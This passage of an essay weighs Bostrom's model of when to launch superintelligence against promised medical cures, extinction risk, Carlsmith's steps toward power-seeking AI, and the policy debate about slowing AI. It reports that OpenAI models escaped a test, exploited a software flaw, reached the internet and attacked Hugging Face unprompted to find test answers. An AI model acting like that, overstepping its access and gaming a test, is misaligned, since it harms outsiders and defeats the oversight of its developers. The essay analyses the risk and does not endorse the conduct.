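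A 20% risk therefore justifies waiting anywhere from a few months to more than a decade, depending on the promised lifespan. The best wait also depends on how fast safety work reduces the risk. If safety work makes no progress, waiting gains nothing, and with 1,400 years at stake people should launch at once even at a 95% risk. If it halves the risk every year, people facing a 20% risk should wait two years and seven months.

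Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest just after developers build a system capable enough to be dangerous, when researchers can test that system directly. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for a year, and more slowly after that. The best pause in that scenario is about 16 months, whether the initial risk is 20% or 50%. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it widely.

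He assumes a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which gives the average person 40 more years but makes waiting look much worse than it is. At that rate, 205 million people would die in the first year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the population. The actual rate is lower because most people are far from old, so their chance of dying is small now and much larger later. Putting 0.75% into his formula lowers the level of risk at which people should launch from 19% to 6%. Someone facing a 20% risk should then wait about 11 years instead of 8 months. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they grow older, so ten years may be a better estimate. Even if superintelligence did bring 1,400-year lives, the case for a very short pause would be much weaker than it looks in his paper.

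Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, because treatments have to pass long trials and then reach people around the world. Treatments invented by superintelligence would face the same delays, but in his model the death rate drops on the day of the launch. If the drop came twenty years later, the acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice would fall only from 97% to 95%, because a gain of 1,400 years is still enormous when it comes late. To weaken Bostrom's argument much, a sceptic has to doubt that superintelligence would add centuries to people's lives, or give later years less weight.

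### The missing future people

When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum about AI risk, several readers objected to counting only people now alive. One argued that any earlier generation that reasoned this way would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago. Another pointed out that a sum of healthy years leaves out things people want, such as happy lives for their children, a world that does not end, and a world they can understand.

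Bostrom replied that he would not endorse this viewpoint as the whole truth, but that it could be one part of a more complicated view. He thinks working out what each part implies is a sensible way to begin. In a 2003 paper he had instead counted everyone who might ever live, and found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. He also said that concern for children favours waiting while concern for elderly parents favours speed, so the two may roughly cancel out.

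His reply about parents and children covers relatives who are already alive, but not the wish that humanity should continue. Even a moderate version of that wish lowers the acceptable risk. Suppose people value humanity's survival after their own deaths as much as 200 more years of their own lives. Each of them would then lose the equivalent of 240 years through extinction, instead of 40. If superintelligence gave them 1,400 years left to live, the acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice would fall from 97% to 85%. If it gave them 60, the risk would fall from 33% to 8%. Including future generations in the calculation therefore matters more to people who expect modest medical gains.

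Another reader defended Bostrom's approach, arguing that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, and citing falling birth rates as evidence. That may well describe how people behave, but someone who has no children may still be horrified at the thought of nobody having children.

Jones does count future people, but he raises a related problem. In his model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people feel that the extinction risk is worse, since nobody would be left to recover, and Jones accepts that their view could lead to lower limits on acceptable risk than his.

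### Who agreed to the operation?

Surgeons need a patient's consent before operating, but nobody can ask 8.2 billion people, and launching the AI would expose those who refused to the same risk as those who agreed. One reader objected that Bostrom's surgery analogy ignores the patient's wishes and leaves the decision to a planner who adds up everyone's welfare.

Bostrom answered that a patient makes the final choice but can still use an analysis of the odds, which doesn't settle who should decide. He expects the real decision about AI to come from processes that are neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks it helps people to know which decision to push for. This is a fair defence of analysing the odds, but it doesn't justify acting on the analysis without permission, because an operation can be in a patient's interest and still be wrong to perform against his will.

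The risk worth accepting also differs between people, which an average hides. Suppose AI would add ten years to everyone's life. By Bostrom's formula, an 80-year-old with 8 years left should accept up to a 56% risk of dying now, while a 20-year-old with 60 years left should accept up to 14%. Bostrom recognises this conflict and thinks the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch. Jones reaches a similar conclusion about the poor, because extra wealth would improve their lives most. But Bostrom and Jones both assume in their calculations that the benefits reach everyone. If AI's cures spread as slowly as hepatitis C pills have, poor people would bear the full risk of extinction for a smaller chance of a cure.

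### Problems with both models

In both models, AI either succeeds or kills everyone. Bostrom notes that a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, might leave some people alive, which would make a higher chance of misalignment tolerable. But survivors might live under a permanent dictatorship or in conditions they would think worse than death, and neither model accounts for such outcomes. Including them would lower the acceptable risk, though nobody has good figures for how likely they are.

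People could also get some of the cures without taking the largest risk. AI tools that only design proteins or search for drug targets are much less dangerous than a system that could take control of its own development. In a variation on his main results, Bostrom writes that if people knew ageing would slow by 90% within five years without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching it. Their risk of dying during that wait would be no higher than over less than ten years at today's death rates. Progress in ordinary medicine and narrow AI tools therefore weakens the medical case for hurrying towards superintelligence.

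Bostrom's reply to people who want a pause is mostly practical. A government might impose one too early, and people might then refuse another when it mattered. Developers might move to countries with weaker rules, or armies might carry on in secret. Computers would keep improving during a pause, so AI might advance very suddenly when it ended. A temporary halt might also become permanent. Because of these dangers, a year's delay might cut the risk of extinction by less than the simple count assumes, or even increase it. But the dangers vary greatly with the kind of pause. Bostrom sees fewer problems if a leading company uses its head start for extra testing, and notes that such a pause ends by itself when competitors catch up.

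He concludes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, summed up the argument less cautiously in a headline as "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". It did mention at the very end that slowing down might make sense.

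## Whether warnings about AI should be discounted too

The calculations so far discount the promised cures but not the risk of extinction, which looks unfair to people who want AI companies to hurry. AI has neither cured most diseases nor killed everyone, so both forecasts are untested, and they come partly from the same people. On this view, a consistent reader should discount both by the same amount, which would leave their relative weight unchanged.

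In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei repeats word for word the definition of powerful AI on which he had based his promises. He imagines 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, and asks what a national security adviser should fear. Among his answers are that these people might have hostile goals, that terrorists might use their skills, and that a dictator might control them. He hedges the warnings much as he hedged the promises, saying that AI may advance far more slowly than he imagines and that some or all of the dangers may never appear.

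Amodei's motives are open to question both when he promises benefits and when he warns of danger. Critics have accused him of hype and of seeking rules that would suit his own company. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told AI executives to stop pretending that their reasons for slowing down were "purely altruistic", since a damaging cyberattack would expose them to lawsuits, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). An executive's promises and warnings are therefore both weak evidence. But Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others with no AI model to sell have also argued that AI is dangerous, so distrusting Amodei is not enough to dismiss the argument.

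### Which doubts cancel

Let *a* be the chance that powerful AI arrives, *b* the chance that the promised cures follow if it does, and *c* the amount by which a year's delay would cut the chance of extinction if it does. With the same figures as in the earlier count of lives, a year's delay

costs 48 million × *a* × *b* lives and saves 8.2 billion × *a* × *c* lives.

Because *a* appears on both sides, it doesn't affect which side is larger. The table assumes that safety researchers remove a tenth of the risk in a year, so a 1% risk gives a *c* of 0.1 percentage points. All the inputs are illustrative.

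| What the reader doubts | Powerful AI arrives | Cures follow | Extinction follows | Lives a year's delay costs | Lives it saves | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 1% | 48 million | 8.2 million | Hurry |
| The arrival | 20% | 100% | 1% | 9.6 million | 1.6 million | Hurry |
| The cures | 100% | 10% | 1% | 4.8 million | 8.2 million | Wait |
| The arrival and the cures | 20% | 10% | 1% | 960,000 | 1.6 million | Wait |
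| The arrival, the cures and the danger | 20% | 10% | 0.1% | 960,000 | 160,000 | Hurry |

Doubting that powerful AI will arrive shrinks both totals by the same proportion. Discounting the cures reverses the answer, and discounting the danger equally restores it. The symmetry argument is therefore arithmetically correct, but it supports speed only if the steps from powerful AI to extinction deserve as large a discount as the steps from powerful AI to cures.

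The chance that powerful AI arrives does not cancel out completely, because a slowdown also does some harm even if powerful AI never comes, such as the loss of income that weaker systems would have produced. Suppose that harm is as bad as losing 500,000 lives. In the fourth row, waiting still comes out ahead by about 180,000 lives. If the chance of arrival were 5% instead of 20%, waiting would save only about 170,000 lives on balance before subtracting the 500,000, so it would come out behind. Anyone who thinks powerful AI is very unlikely this century has a reason to oppose expensive precautions, though not to expect cures.

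Doubts about biology also weaken the warnings a little. If living things are too complicated for AI to understand quickly, terrorists will find it harder to use AI to make a new disease. But most of the discount on cures comes from trials, approval and the time treatments take to reach patients, and a terrorist needs neither trials nor approval. Other dangers don't involve biology. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did everything on computers, where AI is already strongest.

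### Warnings have steps of their own

A catastrophe also requires several things to happen in turn. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out six of them in a 2021 report on AI systems that seek power, and gave each a probability for the period up to 2070:

- Building powerful, goal-directed AI becomes possible and affordable (65%).
- People have strong incentives to build it (80%).
- Making it safe is much harder than making a dangerous version that people will still want to use (40%).
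- Some such systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
- The problem grows until humanity permanently loses control (40%).
- That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Carlsmith's figures multiply to about 5%. Only the first concerns whether advanced AI arrives, and without it the chance is about 8%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Yudkowsky's complaints about multiplying steps apply here as much as they do to cures, since if one safeguard fails, others probably will too.

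Amodei thinks the strongest version of the warning, that powerful AI will inevitably seek power and destroy humanity, depends on "hidden assumptions". The main one is that an AI would pursue a single narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of human-like motives from the text they learn from. In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a forum discussion of his essay, one contributor objects that this is a carefully argued conclusion, not an assumption. Amodei rejects only the theoretical argument that disaster is inevitable or probable. He still considers it a real danger, because models behave in strange ways their makers did not intend, and some of that behavior could be destructive and persistent.

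The promised cures have precedents that the warnings lack. Medicine has eradicated smallpox and can cure hepatitis C, so diseases can clearly be cured, while no technology has ever wiped out humanity. But this is only weak evidence against the warnings, because nobody would be alive to record an extinction, and surviving past inventions is weak evidence that we would survive one that can act on its own.

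Warnings of smaller disasters do have a record, and it is mixed. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and he was badly wrong. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the layer is now recovering. A count of disasters that never came would include both, even though Ehrlich was mistaken and people prevented the other disaster by acting on the warning. Promised cures that fail to appear don't raise this problem, because nobody tries to stop them.

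Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the chance of an AI disaster depends on what developers and governments do, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. A low estimate of the risk may therefore already assume a lot of safety work, and if it does, it is not a reason to do less.

Some of the early steps towards harm have already happened. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes how OpenAI's models got out of a test in July. They exploited an unknown flaw in one program, gained access to a computer with an internet connection, and attacked Hugging Face, without being told to, after concluding that it might hold the test answers. OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' tendency to refuse such tasks, and nobody was hurt. The incident is good evidence that capable systems sometimes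 harm outsiders in pursuit of a goal, but much weaker evidence that they could take permanent control. The evidence for AI-designed drugs is similarly limited, with encouraging Phase 1 results but little yet on whether the drugs cure more patients.

In September Amodei worried that a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anyone can check that claim, at least partly, by September 2027. If nothing like it looks possible by then, his other warnings will deserve a larger discount. His promises will too if powerful AI has not arrived by 2031.

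### Why an irreversible loss counts differently

A reader who gives both the cures and the catastrophe a low probability still has a reason to treat them differently, because only one of the two mistakes can be corrected. If developers wait and AI turns out to be safe, they can launch it later and help everyone who falls ill from then on. If they launch and it kills everyone, the cures are lost too. People who die during the wait cannot be brought back either, but the survivors can still change their minds.

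In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed decisions about whether to develop wild land. They showed that when one choice is permanent and people expect to learn more, postponing that choice has a value that a simple comparison of average outcomes leaves out.

Suppose powerful AI has a 10% chance of carrying a 5% risk of killing everyone, and is otherwise harmless. Launching it at once would kill 41 million people on average. Suppose also that a year of testing would show whether it is dangerous. If the promised cures have a 10% chance of arriving, delaying them by a year would lead to 4.8 million deaths on average. If developers found the danger and needed five more years to remove it, the longer delay would add 2.4 million deaths on average, because it would happen only one time in ten. Testing the AI and removing any danger would therefore lead to about 7 million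 deaths and prevent 41 million. But if the tests failed to show whether the AI was dangerous and developers launched it anyway, the year's delay would lead to 4.8 million deaths without preventing any.

The case for waiting therefore depends on whether researchers would learn something in the meantime, and Amodei has changed his mind about that. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. He thinks studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong.

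A remote danger does not always outweigh the cures just because it is irreversible. Among the 8.2 billion people now alive, removing a one-in-a-million risk of extinction saves 8,200 lives on average. Delaying the cures by a year would lose 480,000 lives on average, even if they have only a 1% chance of arriving. A risk that small can outweigh the cures only if the count includes enormous numbers of future people, and then the answer depends mostly on how many of them there would be.

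### Cure promises in the argument about slowing down

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by Marc Andreessen, an investor whose firm backs AI companies, is the best-known case against any delay to AI. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that preventing an AI that could have saved people is "a form of murder". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his view that medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together.

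Andreessen's first claim still holds after a very large discount. As long as AI has some chance of saving lives, slowing it leads to some deaths on average. But he leaves out the people AI might kill. If delay is murder because it probably leads to deaths, then launching an AI with a 1% chance of killing everyone is 82 million murders. Fortune (2023) made the same objection by asking about the lives that AI could end, and also asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine. The causes of death on Andreessen's list, which TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen* reprints, include car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. Self-driving cars could prevent many crashes without any system that could also design a virus or run a laboratory.

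Amodei opens his September essay by saying he still expects cures for most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He then asks the industry to slow down, and thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. If the cures were certain to arrive and prevented 80% of deaths, a two-year delay would result in 96 million deaths that the cures would have prevented. Counting only lives, the delay would be justified if it cut the risk of extinction by at least about 1.2 percentage points. Amodei doesn't make this calculation. His request makes sense if he thinks the risk is at least that large, privately discounts the cures, or gives great weight to disasters short of extinction.

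By November Amodei was offering much less than a year. Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each record-setting model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called this a small first step and an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He had compared the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in fog near the Grand Canyon, and thought Amodei was now proposing 85. Häggström assumes six more generations of Claude, over which the waits would total 12 weeks. They would delay medical research very little, because Anthropic could still use each new model for biology from the first day.

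In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that AI "could help create a dramatically better future". They named no diseases, and they treated that future as a reason for care. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They wanted to prepare for a slowdown and did not call for an immediate one, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Preparing delays no cures, so even someone who fully believes Amodei's promise could sign. The signatories disagreed about using such methods. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, Gold (2026) reported for CNN in *Employees at the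 world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

President Trump's case against slowing AI barely depends on cures. On 29 September he promised never to "stifle the growth" of a technology he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution, according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*. He described a race with China in which there is no second place. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium for the same reason. A White House statement that month did list medicine among the fields where AI lets people do what was previously impossible, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But discounting the promised cures will not change the mind of someone who opposes a slowdown because he fears losing to China.

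### Medical progress during a slowdown

Andreessen's claim also assumes that slowing AI means slowing medicine, which is truer for some treatments than others. The proposals to slow AI concern ever more capable general systems, and most would let researchers keep using existing models.

| Medical gain | What it mainly needs | Effect of slowing the most powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Better molecules for known targets, as with zasocitinib | Specialised design software and laboratory tests | Small |
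| New uses for existing drugs, as with the Castleman patient | Models that rank known drugs, and small trials | Small |
| Faster trials | Simpler rules, quicker recruitment, accepted early measurements | Almost none |
| Targets for poorly understood diseases such as Alzheimer's | Better human data, and perhaps powerful AI | Some delay |
| A tenfold rise in major discoveries, or a treatment that reverses ageing | Powerful AI, if they are possible at all | Delay about as long as the slowdown |

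The promises in the rows near the top are more modest but deserve much smaller discounts. For example, quicker recruitment and shorter gaps between trials could save several years on every new drug. A two-year slowdown would postpone only the drugs that depend on more powerful AI. If trials were reformed during those two years, even those drugs could reach patients sooner than they would have with neither the slowdown nor the reform.

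Research on childhood cancer shows how much of this work needs money more than intelligence. In September 2025 Trump promised to defeat the disease "once and for all" with the help of AI, and told the young patients beside him that they would all be better very soon. Christensen (2025), in *After cuts to research funding, Trump pledges millions for pediatric cancer initiative*, reports that Trump's order added $50 million to a project that collects data on every young American with cancer. Part of the money will pay for research that applies AI to the disease. Hebenstreit, McCarty and many others say biology needs better data of this kind, and a pause in building larger general models would not interrupt its collection.

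The same administration had cancelled several hundred million dollars of science grants and proposed cutting the National Cancer Institute's research programmes by more than 37%. A network of hospitals that had given children with brain tumours access to experimental treatments for 25 years learned that it would lose its federal funding, and some families who had hoped to join its trials had to look elsewhere. Since 1975 the death rate from childhood cancer has fallen by more than half, mostly through trials of this kind and without help from AI. A government that wanted to protect patients from the effects of a slowdown could start by funding such trials.

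The line between specialised and general AI is not sharp, however. Claude designed its protein binders by directing specialised programs, and a more capable general model would probably direct them better. General models also write much of the code that researchers use to build specialised ones. Specialised tools can be dangerous too, since software that designs a useful protein might also help someone design a toxin. Medicine would therefore lose something from a slowdown even in the upper rows of the table, but far less than everything Amodei promises.
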